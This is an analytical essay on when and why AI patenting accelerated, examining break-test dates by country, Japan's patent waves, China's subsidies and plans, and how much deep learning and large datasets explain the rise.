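According to figures from Damioli and colleagues, service industries outside ICT filed about 12% of the 2,372 AI families in 2000. If we apply these industries' 2016 share of 36% to the 14,242 families of 2015, we can roughly estimate that their filings grew by an average of 21% a year between 2000 and 2015, while those of all other applicants grew by 10% a year.

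If both groups had grown at those rates throughout, total growth would still have risen as services gained share, but only from about 12% a year in 2000–2005 to 13.6% in 2010–2015. It actually rose from 6.3% to 20.5%, so the shift towards services explains less than two percentage points of the 14-point increase.

If industries were divided more finely, the changing mix would probably explain somewhat more of the acceleration. But most of it must have come from faster growth within industries. For example, ICT services' share of AI patenting stayed at about 11% throughout, so their patenting must have sped up about as much as the total.

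## Did all countries speed up together?

Guidetti and colleagues ran their break test on countries as well as on CPC sections. They report these dates:

| Country | Core AI | AI-enhanced robots | Traditional robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2000, 2015 | 2011, 2015 | 2011, 2015 |
| China | 2015 | 2011, 2015 | 2011, 2015 |
| Europe | 2014 | 2010, 2015 | 2002, 2012 |
| Japan | 2011, 2015 | 2011, 2015 | 1984, 2011, 2015 |
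| South Korea | – | 2005, 2015 | 2004, 2008 |

At face value, core AI patenting changed pace in 2014 or 2015 everywhere except South Korea. That is late enough for deep learning to have contributed.

A surge in China alone could produce the same break dates in other countries. Guidetti and colleagues divide each country's count by total patenting in the same year, but don't say whether the break tests use the original counts or these relative figures. Their charts by country show shares of world AI patenting. Suppose the United States files 400 of the world's 1,000 AI patents and China files 200. If China doubles its filings and every other country's stay the same, the US share falls from 40% to 33%. The table gives the date of each break but not its direction, so a fall in share would look the same as an acceleration.

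The study pairs each date with an event. For core AI, these include Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind (Europe, 2014), the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan (China, 2015), and the use of AI after the Tohoku earthquake (Japan, 2011). Guidetti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the events after finding the dates. Almost every recent year has some event like these, so the matches are not evidence of a cause. The 2015 match for the United States, the formation of OpenAI, is nearly impossible because the founders announced it on 11 December, too late to affect that year's filings.

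The study suggests humanoid robots and driverless cars as reasons for the American break in 2000. The change in US publication rules described earlier is a more likely reason, because it raised the recorded number of US filings from late 2000.

### Two ways to assign a patent to a country

A patent's filing office shows where the applicant wants protection, usually because it has customers or competitors there, while the applicant's country shows who is seeking that protection. If foreign companies become more interested in the Chinese market and file more patents there, China's count rises by filing office but not by applicant's country.

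In the data from Guidetti and colleagues, countries' shares differ depending on whether patents are counted by filing office or by applicant. By filing office, no country dominated in the early years, and the US share began to grow in the early 2000s. By applicant, Japan had a large share at first, and the United States led through the late 1990s and 2000s. China's share rose steeply from the mid-2010s under both methods.

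Each method also has its own errors. The study assigns each patent family to one office, normally that of its most-cited member. American patents tend to collect many citations, so a Japanese invention with a US counterpart may well count as American. Applicant data have gaps, especially for China, Japan and South Korea. The three economists looked up applicants' missing countries by hand and left out patents whose country they couldn't confirm.

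Nana Bianca's *Charted*, a coworking company's repost of PATSTAT figures, gives yearly shares of the world's AI patents:

| Year | China | United States | Rest of Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 13.4% | 40.0% | 37.2% | 8.6% |
| 2012 | 21.2% | 34.6% | 35.9% | 7.8% |
| 2014 | 18.1% | 42.1% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| 2016 | 31.3% | 39.2% | 22.5% | 6.3% |
| 2018 | 43.8% | 28.7% | 20.8% | 6.1% |
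| 2020 | 50.2% | 26.5% | 18.8% | 4.1% |
| 2023 | 69.7% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 2.8% |

These appear to be shares of granted patents, because *Venture capital investment in AI by country and region, 2016-2025* gives the same 69.7% for China's share of AI grants.

Europe's share of the world's AI patents fell by two thirds, but its number of AI patents still grew. Applying its 2010 and 2023 shares to Stanford HAI's world totals for 2010 and 2024 gives an estimated rise in European grants from about 330 to roughly 3,700.

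China's share is much smaller among patents that companies file internationally. The OECD studied the 2,000 companies that spend the most on research and development. ITIF (2019) reports that 43% of the inventors behind their international AI patents in 2014–2016 were in Japan, 20% in the United States, and 10% each in the European Union, China and South Korea. The comparison is somewhat unfair to China because it leaves out universities, which file many Chinese AI patents.

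### Japan's two waves

Japan has the best national series for dating a break. Its patent office counts AI applications by filing year back to 1988 under a single definition, which combines classification codes and keywords much as WIPO does. The count includes applications that never reached publication, so truncation is a smaller problem than usual. These figures come from the Japan Patent Office's *特許庁ステータスレポート2020* (2020), a yearly status report:

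| Filing year | AI applications | Per 10,000 applications of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1,167 | – |
| 1991 | 2,509 | 68 |
| 1996 | 1,150 | 31 |
| 2001 | 1,242 | 28 |
| 2006 | 1,080 | 26 |
| 2010 | 1,052 | 31 |
| 2011 | 1,031 | 30 |
| 2012 | 952 | 28 |
| 2013 | 963 | 29 |
| 2014 | 1,084 | 33 |
| 2015 | 1,304 | 41 |
| 2016 | 1,858 | 58 |
| 2017 | 3,065 | 96 |

AI patenting in Japan therefore boomed twice. According to the Japan Patent Office's *Recent Trends in AI-related Inventions* (2024), expert systems and other knowledge-based programs were popular in the first wave, and researchers also worked on neural networks. The wave ended because programmers couldn't write rules for every situation and the neural networks of the time performed too poorly. Applications fell by more than half in five years and stayed low for nearly two decades. WIPO's world total shows no such decline, so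 growth in other countries must have offset Japan's.

Japan's second wave of AI patenting began in 2014. AI applications grew by 13% that year, 20% in 2015, 42% in 2016 and 65% in 2017. Total patent applications in Japan fell over the same years, so a general rise in patenting can't explain the growth. Machine learning's share of applications in the patent office's code for core AI technology had long been 50% to 60%, but it began to rise around 2013 and reached about 90% in 2019.

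Repeating the earlier break test on these counts puts the best single break in 2014. The test uses annual log growth from 1997 to 2017, with at least four years on each side of the break. The F statistic is 30 for a break in 2014 and only 6 for one in 2011, compared with a threshold of about 8.6. The best date is still 2014 if the data start in 1992, just after the first peak.

The four-year minimum also makes 2014 the latest date the test could return. With a minimum of three years the date moves to 2015, and with two it moves to 2016, because growth kept rising. So Japan clearly accelerated, but it did so gradually.

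These counts do not support the 2011 break in Japanese core AI that Guidetti and colleagues report. Applications fell slightly in 2011 and again in 2012. The break may reflect that decline, or a fall in Japan's share as other countries grew.

The Japan Patent Office's *Recent Trends in AI-related Inventions* (2026) reports about 11,400 applications in 2023. The office has changed its method between editions, so the newer figures can't directly extend the table. For core AI technology, for example, the 2024 edition reports about 3,000 applications in 2022, and the 2026 edition reports about 2,400 in 2023. At least part of that apparent fall may be because the later edition excludes quantum computing.

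### Europe and South Korea

Europe's break in 2014 is harder to check. When Guidetti and colleagues sort patents by filing office, they put the European Patent Office under "Rest of the World", together with international applications, so their European series leaves out the main route to patent protection across Europe. They don't say whether the break dates come from this series or from the one that sorts patents by applicant.

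Other European figures are mostly shares and totals, which can't show when a break occurred. Science|Business reports an OECD finding that the EU's share of AI patents had fallen to 12% by 2015, while China had tripled its contribution. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of patents from 2010 to 2023, finds that Europe has only a limited share. The Japan Patent Office's international survey, *AI関連発明の出願動向調査（国際編）* (2025), counts about 6,300 patent families in core AI technology from German applicants since 2015, compared with about 9,800 from Japanese applicants and about 52,500 from American ones.

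South Korea probably has no break in core AI because its growth came late. According to *Venture capital investment in AI by country and region, 2016-2025*, Korean AI applications grew by 46% a year between 2015 and 2022, a fourteenfold increase. The Japanese survey finds that Korean applicants overtook American ones in core AI technology in 2022, though it treats that year's data as provisional. Guidetti and colleagues end their series in 2018, so most of this growth came either after the series ended or too close to its end for a break test to detect.

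### China's AI boom and its patent boom

China's lead in AI patents is partly a lead in patents of every kind. Fang and colleagues applied their broad definition of AI to patents granted by both countries' offices. For China they counted only invention patents, the kind that requires a full examination. They found the following for 2023:

| | China | United States | China ÷ United States |
|---|---|---|---|
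| AI patents granted | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| All patents granted | 895,488 | 227,499 | 3.9 |
| AI share | 20.5% | 21.2% | – |

China granted almost four times as many AI patents as the United States, but it also granted almost four times as many patents overall. On this definition, its lead is entirely due to the size of its patent system.

It doesn't account for China's growth, however. In 2014 AI made up only 3% of Chinese grants, compared with 15% of American ones. The Chinese share therefore rose almost sevenfold in nine years:

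(20.5 ÷ 3)^(1/9) − 1 = 24%

Chinese patent grants boomed in general, but AI grants in China grew on average about 24% a year faster than Chinese grants overall. For the United States, as shown earlier, the difference is only about 4%.

The 3% may be too low, because Fang and colleagues trained their classifier on US patents. They checked that the Chinese patents it selects cite American AI patents and share vocabulary with them, but they didn't report these checks year by year. If the classifier missed a larger share of Chinese AI patents in 2014 than in 2023, it would exaggerate the rise.

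A narrower definition gives China a larger lead. The 2026 survey from the Japan Patent Office counts applications with the code for core AI technology. In China they rose from 1,226 in 2014 to 101,459 in 2023, or 63% a year. In the United States they rose from 2,733 to 19,336, or 24% a year. China went from less than half the American number to more than five times as many. Chinese applicants filed 91.3% of China's applications over the ten years, so foreign companies did not drive the increase.

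The United States and China didn't speed up in the same AI techniques at the same time. Fang and colleagues found that US patents on language processing rose steadily to 7,930 in 2020 and then declined. In China, such patents grew rapidly only after 2020, and patents on computer vision accelerated in 2022. IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026) notes that generative AI patenting has recently grown faster in the United States than in China, although China remains the largest source.

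### Subsidies, targets and plans

Chinese local governments began to subsidise patent applications in 1999, and most provinces did so by the late 2000s. In its five-year plan for 2016–2020, the national government also set a target of 12 invention patents per 10,000 people by 2020, about twice the 2015 level. Critics argue that such policies led applicants to file many low-quality patents. In 2021 the Chinese patent office ordered an end to subsidies for applications.

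General patent subsidies poorly explain a break in AI patenting around 2015. They started long before then and rewarded patents in every field, so they should have raised AI and other patenting together. They can help explain why China has so many patents, but not why AI's share of them rose so fast.

Plans that favour particular technologies could change that share. In May 2015 the Chinese government published "Made in China 2025", which promotes robots and other advanced manufacturing. In July 2017 it published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims for world leadership by 2030. The first plan could have affected filings in late 2015 at the earliest, and the second came too late to cause a break in 2015. China's share of the world's AI grants had also doubled between 2014 and 2017, and most of those patents came from applications filed before the second plan.

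The 2017 plan may have kept growth high afterwards. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more than 30,000 AI filings in China in 2019, up 52.4% from the year before. That implies about 20,000 in 2018, but Mondaq gives 94,539 for that year. The gap must come mostly from different definitions of AI, so combining official Chinese figures from different reports could easily create a false break.

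Fang and colleagues tested whether Chinese AI patents have any real value by measuring how listed companies' share prices moved around the announcement of each patent. They found that investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents in both countries. This is good evidence against the idea that companies filed AI patents only to collect subsidies. But this method can't value university patents, because universities have no share price, and the data exclude applications that the patent office never granted, which are the most likely to be of low quality.

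Fang and colleagues used citations to measure how much private Chinese firms build on the work of universities and state-owned companies. They compared each group's share of the citations made by private firms with its share of patents, then scaled the results to add up to 1. For AI patents, private firms scored 0.467, state-owned companies 0.321, and universities and other research institutions 0.212. They added the last two to get 0.533 and concluded that private firms build more on the state sector than on each other.

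That conclusion doesn't follow. If private firms had no preference, each of the three groups would score 0.333 and any two would total 0.667, which is more than the state sector's 0.533. Relative to the number of patents available, private firms cite universities less than half as often as they cite other private firms. This gives the critics some support, though it doesn't prove that university patents are poor.

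### Universities and robots

Universities account for 22.7% of Chinese AI patent families in the data from Guidetti and colleagues, but only 2.1% of American ones. The true difference in who does the research may be even greater, because about half of the families in each country list individuals as applicants. If we exclude those, universities account for 46% of Chinese families and 4% of American ones.

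Their role has also grown. In the Japan Patent Office's international survey, universities were six of the 20 largest owners of core AI families from 2015–2019 and twelve of the 20 largest for 2020–2024. All of these universities were Chinese. Targets and subsidies may well influence universities more than companies, because companies usually expect a patent to earn money.

Guidetti and colleagues also tested which kinds of patents move together in each country. Two series are cointegrated if they keep returning to a stable relationship, however far each one drifts. They found that core AI and AI-enhanced robot patents are cointegrated in China, whether counted by filing office or by applicant. In Japan the two are cointegrated only by filing office, and in the United States, Europe and South Korea they are not cointegrated by either method.

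The Chinese result is fairly robust. A cointegration test needs a stricter threshold than an ordinary unit-root test, about −3.5 instead of −3.0 at the 5% level for a series of this length. The study seems to have used the ordinary thresholds, because it marks some values near −3.0 as significant. China's values of −5.07 by filing office and −4.71 by applicant are significant under either threshold, while Japan's −3.60 only just meets the stricter one.

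Guidetti and colleagues link the contrast to China's state-led innovation system and America's more market-driven one. But the two Chinese series might also move together because both were tiny until the 2000s and then grew with Chinese patenting in general. The test doesn't show when either series sped up.

### The world total without China

Most Chinese inventions are protected only in China. Chinese applicants filed 66,400 patent applications abroad in 2018, compared with about 230,000 by American applicants, according to the Manila Bulletin (2019). China's patent office received more than 1.5 million applications that year. If domestic policy inflated Chinese filings, the world total could show a break that has little to do with invention elsewhere.

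The yearly shares make it possible to estimate how much difference China makes. Between 2010 and 2014 the rest of the world's share of AI patents fell only from 86.6% to 81.9%. Between 2014 and 2023 it fell to 30.3%. The table shows what this would mean if world AI grants had grown by a constant 29% a year, their average from 2010 to 2024:

| Period | World | World without China |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 29% | 27% |
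| 2014–2023 | 29% | 16% |

Most of the growth in AI grants in the early 2010s therefore came from outside China, and any acceleration in those years would still appear with China excluded. After 2014, China accounts for a large part of the growth. The world growth rate varied from year to year, but this difference between the two periods doesn't depend on it. Grants lag applications by a few years, so the corresponding change in applications came earlier.

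D'Alessandro's data provide a more direct check because they exclude inventions protected only in China. They still show a sharp rise after 2010, but nobody has published a formal break test on that series.

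## How much of the rise can deep learning and large datasets explain?

AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in autumn 2012, so it could have caused a break in AI patenting in 2014 or 2015, but not in 2010 or 2011.

According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep network in the contest in 2010 or 2011. AlexNet was the only one in 2012, and by 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning. Even specialists who compared their scores every year therefore took about two years to switch. Companies outside the contest probably took longer, so we would expect AlexNet's effect on patents to be small in 2013 and to become large in 2014 or 2015.

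David, de Souza and Schommer (2026), in *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom*, find a boom with about the right timing for deep learning to explain it. US patent applications with AI terms in their titles grew roughly tenfold in the four years from 2015, or about 78% a year. They credit deep learning, the use of graphics processors to train networks, AlexNet and the abundance of data on the internet, but don't test any of these causes. The graphics-processor research they cite dates from 2009, so the same causes could just as easily explain a break in 2011.

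### Had deep learning already arrived by 2010?

Someone who dates the break to 2010 could argue that AlexNet is too late a milestone. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) dates the emergence of deep learning to around 2010, and the hardware and data behind it are older. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, which lets programmers use graphics processors for general calculation, according to BTW Media's *Jensen Huang's long CUDA bet turned the GPU into a computing platform*. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues showed that graphics processors train deep networks far more efficiently than ordinary processors, and the ImageNet dataset appeared the same year. By 2011 deep networks were beating older methods at speech recognition.

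But few people were using them yet. Convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to, were "largely forsaken by the mainstream computer vision and machine-learning communities" until the 2012 contest, as recalled by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning.

Deep-learning patents were also too few to explain much of the rise. WIPO found only 118 deep-learning filings in 2013, about one for every 80 machine-learning filings. In Damioli and colleagues' data, the annual number of AI patent families rose by 2,706 between 2010 and 2012. Even if there had been no deep-learning filings in 2010 and as many in 2012 as in 2013, they would account for only about 4% of that rise.

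Speech patents are also evidence against an early deep-learning boom. If success in speech recognition had caused a break in 2010, speech patents should have been among the first to grow faster, but as shown earlier, their growth hardly changed.

Large datasets are a more likely cause of an early acceleration than deep learning, because older kinds of machine learning need data too. By 2010 search engines, online shops and smartphones were producing huge amounts of data. A company could use it to train a support vector machine, a 1990s method that separates examples into groups by finding the widest gap between them. The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence that large datasets raised patent filings in 2010 and 2011.

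### Counting the patents that name deep learning

WIPO's filing counts allow a rough estimate of deep learning's contribution after 2013. The 2013 figure for neural networks below is calculated from their growth rate of 46% a year.

| Technique | 2013 | 2016 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 118 | 2,399 | 2,281 |
| Neural networks | about 2,100 | 6,506 | about 4,400 |
| All machine learning | 9,567 | 20,195 | 10,628 |

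Deep learning accounts for about a fifth of the increase in machine-learning filings:

2,281 ÷ 10,628 = 21%

This calculation compares 2016 with a world in which machine-learning filings stopped growing in 2013. That is a strange baseline, since filings of every kind were growing. Nurton (2019), in *The IP behind the AI boom*, puts the increase across all technologies at 33% over the same three years. Machine learning was also growing much faster than that already, at roughly 23% a year between 2011 and 2013, as estimated earlier. Deep learning's share depends heavily on which baseline we choose:

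| If machine-learning filings had otherwise | Extra filings in 2016 | Deep learning's increase as a share |
|---|---|---|
| stayed at their 2013 level | 10,628 | 21% |
| grown as fast as all patents | about 7,500 | 31% |
| kept growing at 23% a year | about 2,400 | 95% |

Deep learning explains a small part of the growth in machine-learning patents but possibly all of the acceleration after 2013. Excluding patents that name deep learning, machine-learning filings grew by 23.5% a year from 2013 to 2016, almost exactly their earlier rate.

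The last row of the table is uncertain because the 23% comes from rounded averages. If the earlier rate was 21%, deep learning's share of the acceleration falls to 70%, and if it was 24%, deep learning more than accounts for the acceleration. The acceleration was also small, from about 23% to 28% a year. The much larger change in WIPO's total for all AI began with inventions filed before AlexNet, as shown earlier.

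Deep learning's share of the rise in AI patents as a whole is much smaller. Patent offices published 43,187 more AI families in 2017 than in 2011. Even if all 2,399 deep-learning filings from 2016 counted toward that increase, they would make up less than 6% of it. Adding every neural-network filing from 2016 brings the share to 21% at most.

The 2015 jump in the Damioli series gives a similar result. If deep-learning filings grew at a constant rate between 2013 and 2016, they rose from about 320 in 2014 to about 880 in 2015. The number of AI patent families rose by 4,120 that year. So patents that name deep learning account for about 14% of the jump whose timing best fits an AlexNet effect. This figure is rough because it combines two datasets with different definitions of AI.

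All of these shares could be too low. Many patents that rely on deep learning don't name it, partly because a claim limited to deep learning wouldn't cover a competitor who used another method. Some probably use the term "neural network" instead. WIPO's deep-learning and neural-network categories together account for about 42% of the increase in machine-learning filings if the second includes all of the first, and 63% if they don't overlap. Other patents may mention only a "trained model", or protect something that deep learning made worthwhile, such as a camera mount for a self-driving car. Missing data for late 2016 also affect deep learning more than slower-growing techniques, because a larger share of its filings would have come at the end of the year.

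The shares could also be too high. IPWatchdog's *Deep Learning* (2021) describes the term as the current name for what people used to call a "multi-layer neural network", so some of the increase may be relabelling. Deep learning also replaced other methods. A company that would have patented a fault detector anyway might build it with a deep network instead of a support vector machine, which adds one to WIPO's deep-learning count but doesn't change the total number of AI patents.

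Filings for older methods were still growing, though. Machine-learning filings outside neural networks and deep learning grew by 15% to 22% a year, depending on how much those two categories overlap, compared with 10% for all patents. The State Grid Corporation of China, for example, increased its AI filings by 70% a year between 2013 and 2016, particularly in support vector machines and methods inspired by nature. Something besides deep learning must have encouraged companies to patent these techniques.

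### Papers turned towards learning before patents did

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, looked for the same shift in a longer series. They collected 95,840 scientific papers from 1990 to 2015 and 13,615 US patents granted between 1990 and 2014. They found the papers by keyword, and the patents either by keywords in their titles or by the US patent classes for artificial intelligence and robots. They then sorted both into three fields:

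| Field | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, including neural networks | 61% | 28% |
| Robotics | 22% | 41% |
| Symbolic systems, which manipulate symbols by logical rules | 12% | 29% |

The number of papers on learning grew faster than in the other fields, particularly after 2009. Most of the new work appeared outside computer science. By the end of 2015, nearly two thirds of AI papers were in journals for other subjects, and the number of learning papers in those journals had more than doubled in seven years. The next table compares the number of papers in several subjects in 2004–2006 and 2013–2015.

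| Journal subject | Learning | Robotics | Symbolic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | +258% | +348% | +109% |
| Biology | +133% | +97% | +13% |
| Medicine | +123% | +20% | −13% |
| Economics | +45% | +20% | +25% |
| Computer science | +18% | −8% | +36% |

Cockburn and colleagues link the shift to the surprisingly strong performance of deep networks. But the shift began three years before AlexNet, and their learning category is much broader than deep learning. Its keywords include "machine learning" and "decision-making". A neuroscience paper on how people make decisions could match "decision-making" without any connection to AI, and papers in this category increased most in neuroscience.

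The categories also put much of deep learning's best-known work outside the learning category. "Computer vision" counts as robotics, while "pattern recognition" and "image matching" count as symbolic systems. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), a study of arXiv preprints, found that vision is one of the main uses of deep learning and questioned this classification. A patent titled "Computer vision system with a deep convolutional network" would probably raise the robotics count, so the learning count may be too low for image patents and too high for others.

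Cockburn and colleagues found no comparable shift in patents. All three fields followed similar paths up to 2014, and robotics stayed ahead. But learning patents seemed to accelerate in the last few years of the data, and Cockburn and colleagues expected the shift to become clearer once patent offices had examined more applications.

These patents provide very little evidence about AlexNet's effect. On average, patents in the sample were filed in 2003 and granted in 2007, so a typical patent granted in 2014 was filed around 2010. Only patents granted unusually quickly could reflect the 2012 contest. The late acceleration in learning patents must therefore come mostly from inventions that predate AlexNet, which fits an earlier rise in machine learning of all kinds better than it fits a deep-learning boom.

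Researchers outside the United States produced most of the increase in applied AI papers that began in 2009. For much of the 2000s, learning made up a smaller share of AI papers in the United States than elsewhere, and the American share caught up only around 2013. If patents had followed papers closely, AI patenting should have accelerated later in the United States than elsewhere. Guidetti and colleagues' break dates for individual countries are too close together and too uncertain to check this.

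### From deep-learning papers to patents

Citations can identify patents that use deep learning without naming it. For example, a patent that cites the AlexNet paper probably has some connection to deep learning. If deep learning drove the boom, patents that cite deep learning papers should account for a large part of the growth.

The closest existing series, from Hötte and colleagues, covers US patents that cite any AI paper. It grew at about the same rate in the 2010s as in the 2000s, so there is no sign of a rush to build on AI research. But the series covers all of AI science, from logic to robotics, so a boom in citations to deep learning could easily go unnoticed in the total. It ends with patents granted in 2019, most of which date from 2017 or earlier.

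Other citation studies suggest that computer vision is a good place to look for a link between research and patents. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), which is mainly about research on how people use computers, found that patents cite a larger share of computer-vision papers than of papers on AI in general or language processing. AI inventors also tend to be close to research. The 27% in ITIF's *27 percent of inventors who have earned AI patents have also published* (2020) is the share of AI patents with an inventor who has also published an academic AI paper. For patents in general, the share is less than 10%. Neither finding is tied to a date, so they can't show whether the link grew stronger after 2012.

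A fairly easy direct test would be to list the main deep-learning papers and count, by filing year, the patents that cite them. The data could come from Reliance on Science, a public database that links individual patents to individual papers. Hötte and colleagues took their citations from it, keeping only links with an estimated precision of 99.5% and a recall of 93%. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) similarly counts 7,177 citations to the AlexNet paper in deep-learning publications up to 2018.

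Such a count would still miss the many US patents that cite no papers, but the date when citations took off would be informative even if the count was too low.

### Cheaper inventions, but not in every field

Labelled data, graphics processors and open software could all have raised patenting by making inventions cheaper to develop. Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera to spot cracks in metal parts. In 2005, its engineers would have had to work out which edges and shadows indicate a crack and write a program to measure them. By 2015, they could download a network already trained on ImageNet and adjust it with a few thousand photographs of good and cracked parts, perhaps using a single graphics card. The same steps would work for detecting bruised fruit or faulty stitching, making those applications cheaper to develop too.

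These savings arrived gradually. Programmers could use Nvidia's processors for general calculation from 2007, but they had to write much of the code for neural networks themselves. Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of ready-made neural-network routines, in 2014. Google open-sourced its deep-learning package TensorFlow in November 2015, too late to explain a break that year, though it could have helped to keep growth high afterwards. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes later changes to the chips themselves, such as circuits designed for neural-network calculations. A series of improvements like this should be more likely to produce a gradual acceleration than a sharp break.

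Labels are the hardest of these inputs to obtain. Anyone can label a photograph of a dog, but a specialist has to mark a tumour on a scan, and hospitals can't freely share their records. Cockburn and colleagues point out that the main algorithms are public while the data often aren't, which gives an advantage to whoever holds the data. WIPO suggests that access to specialised data may explain why certain companies lead in particular industries.

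If cheaper inputs drove the boom, patenting should have accelerated most in fields with plenty of labelled data, especially images. The decade figures from Liu and colleagues allow a rough check. The last column of the table below divides each class's growth factor from the 2000s to the 2010s by its factor from the 1990s to the 2000s, so a value of 1 means no acceleration. The descriptions of the data are broad judgements.

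| Class | Labelled data in the early 2010s | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Control of movement, including self-driving | Plentiful for road images | 11 |
| Recognition of images and other data | Plentiful | 5 |
| Robot arms and other manipulators | Scarce for movement, plentiful for vision | 4 |
| Speech | Plentiful | 1.3 |
| Medical diagnosis and surgery | Scarce and expensive | 1 |
| All AI | – | 2.8 |

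Images and medicine fit the prediction, but speech clearly doesn't, even though speech companies had large collections of transcribed recordings and deep networks worked well for them early on. Speech may differ because speech recognition was already an established business, so deep networks mostly replaced older methods in products that companies would have patented anyway. In vision, deep networks made new products possible. Data and deep learning may therefore raise patenting mainly where earlier methods weren't good enough for commercial products.

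Cheap inputs can also lead to inventions that never become patents. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) warns that patent counts miss many AI innovations, especially in open-source software. Google helped other companies invent by giving TensorFlow away, but many of their improvements went into shared code. Patents may therefore understate how much invention deep learning produced.

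### Government data and face recognition in China

A comparison across fields can't rule out that image recognition had more customers. Stronger evidence comes from firms that were alike in other ways but gained access to different amounts of data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, found such firms in China, where police agencies hire private companies to analyse surveillance video. A company with one of these contracts can train its software on the agency's images and then use what it has developed in products for shops or offices. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

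They identified 7,837 Chinese firms in face recognition and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Their method, called triple differences, works as follows:

1. **Before and after.** They measured how each firm's software output changed after its first contract with a public security agency.
2. **With and without.** They used firms that hadn't yet received a contract to remove changes that affected the whole industry, such as national AI policies.
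3. **More and less data.** They compared firms whose contracts gave them a lot of data with firms whose contracts gave them little. A contract counted as data-rich if the agency's prefecture had more surveillance cameras per person than the median.

The last comparison matters most, because any police contract brings money, reputation and political connections. If data-rich contracts raise output more than other police contracts do, the extra data are a likely reason.

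Three years after their first contract, firms with data-rich contracts had released 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-poor contracts, an increase of 20.2% over the level before the contract. The standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.8 to 2.9 products. They had also released 2.9 more products for government use. That is 29% of the 10 government products that the average firm with a data-rich contract had released beforehand, though Beraja and colleagues report the increase as 51.9%.

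Firms with data-rich contracts were on average two and a half years older, had more capital and had already released more software than the other firms. But their output had not been growing faster before the contract, as it should have been if they were going to grow faster anyway. The result also held when the economists allowed for firms' earlier productivity, left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, or counted only major releases. This is good evidence that more data led to more products, although a firm could still have won a data-rich contract because it was about to expand.

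The outcome is software that firms registered with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Registration requires a new release or a major upgrade, while a patent requires an invention that nobody has made public before. A firm could adapt one face-recognition program for banks, schools and shops and register three products with nothing new to patent. It could also patent a new method without registering a product. The effect on patents might therefore be larger or smaller than 20%, or absent.

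Even if every extra product had led to a patent, the direct effect would have been small. The 387 firms in the sample with data-rich first contracts produced 1.9 extra commercial products each over three years, or about 720 in total. By the Japan Patent Office's count, China had more than 100,000 applications in core AI technology in 2023 alone. The full effect of government data must be larger than 720 products, because data-poor contracts also supply some data and the study covers only one industry. But it would have to be many times larger to explain much of China's growth. The contracts start in 2013, so the study provides no evidence about a break in 2010 or 2011.

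*AI-tocracy*, a companion study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, looks at why the Chinese state buys this technology. It finds that local governments bought more face-recognition AI after unrest, and examines whether those purchases led to innovation beyond what the state needed. The study is again about demand and innovation in one industry, not the date of a break in AI patents.

Other studies of firms measure outcomes that are further from AI patenting. A Brookings working paper, *Engineering Value: The Returns to Technological Talent and Investments in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the release of TensorFlow as a sudden increase in the supply of deep-learning skills. It uses more than 180 million LinkedIn job records to identify firms that stood to benefit, but the outcome it measures is their stock-market value. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) finds that firms that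 installed AI products later patented more than firms that didn't. But it counts patents of every kind, so a drug company that used AI to find a molecule and then patented the molecule would raise the count without filing an AI patent. Firms also choose when to adopt AI, and those already planning more research may adopt it first.

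## What else could have caused the rise?

Deep learning came too late to explain faster AI patenting in 2010 or 2011, so something else must have caused that part of the rise. Economists had a similar problem explaining an earlier surge in US patenting. American inventors filed between 40,000 and 80,000 US applications a year from 1900 to 1980, but about 120,000 a year in the decade to 1995, according to NBER's *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution* (1998). The obvious possible cause was a new appeals court for patent cases, which Congress created in 1982. The new court upheld 90% of rulings that someone had infringed a valid patent, while earlier appeals courts had upheld 62%, according to Jaffe's *The U.S. Patent System in Transition* (1999).

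### Better courts or better technology?

Kortum and Lerner (1997), in *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, tested whether the court was responsible. They considered four explanations:

- The court had made patents more valuable, so inventors patented more of what they invented.
- Large companies had lobbied for stronger patents and were now exploiting them.
- New fields such as biotechnology and software offered more to invent.
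- Research of every kind had become more productive.

Filing patterns across countries don't fit the idea that a friendlier American court caused the surge. Such a court makes a US patent more valuable to French and American companies alike, but gives Americans no new reason to file in France. We would therefore expect foreign filings in the United States to grow faster, and Americans not to file more abroad. But foreign filings in the United States, which had been growing quickly since before the 1980s, didn't accelerate, and Americans filed more in other countries too. If inventors had merely begun to patent weaker ideas, we would also expect a larger share of American applications to fail, and that didn't happen.

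The evidence also went against the second and third explanations. New firms and firms with few earlier patents increased their share of patents, so large companies didn't cause the surge. Patenting grew fastest in biotechnology and computing, but it sped up in about 70% of all patent classes. The remaining explanation was a rise in research productivity, which Kortum and Lerner attributed to better management and a shift towards applied work.

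An argument by elimination is reliable only if it considers all the plausible causes. Jaffe also points out that research spending began to rise about a decade before patenting did, although companies normally patent more almost as soon as they spend more on research.

Hall (2004), in *Exploring the Patent Explosion*, dated the surge with a test like the one described earlier, which searches for the year that best fits a break. Hall found that in 1984 growth in US patent applications jumped from 0.3% to 6.9% a year. When Hall tested yearly changes in the number of patents instead of growth rates, the break moved to 1993.

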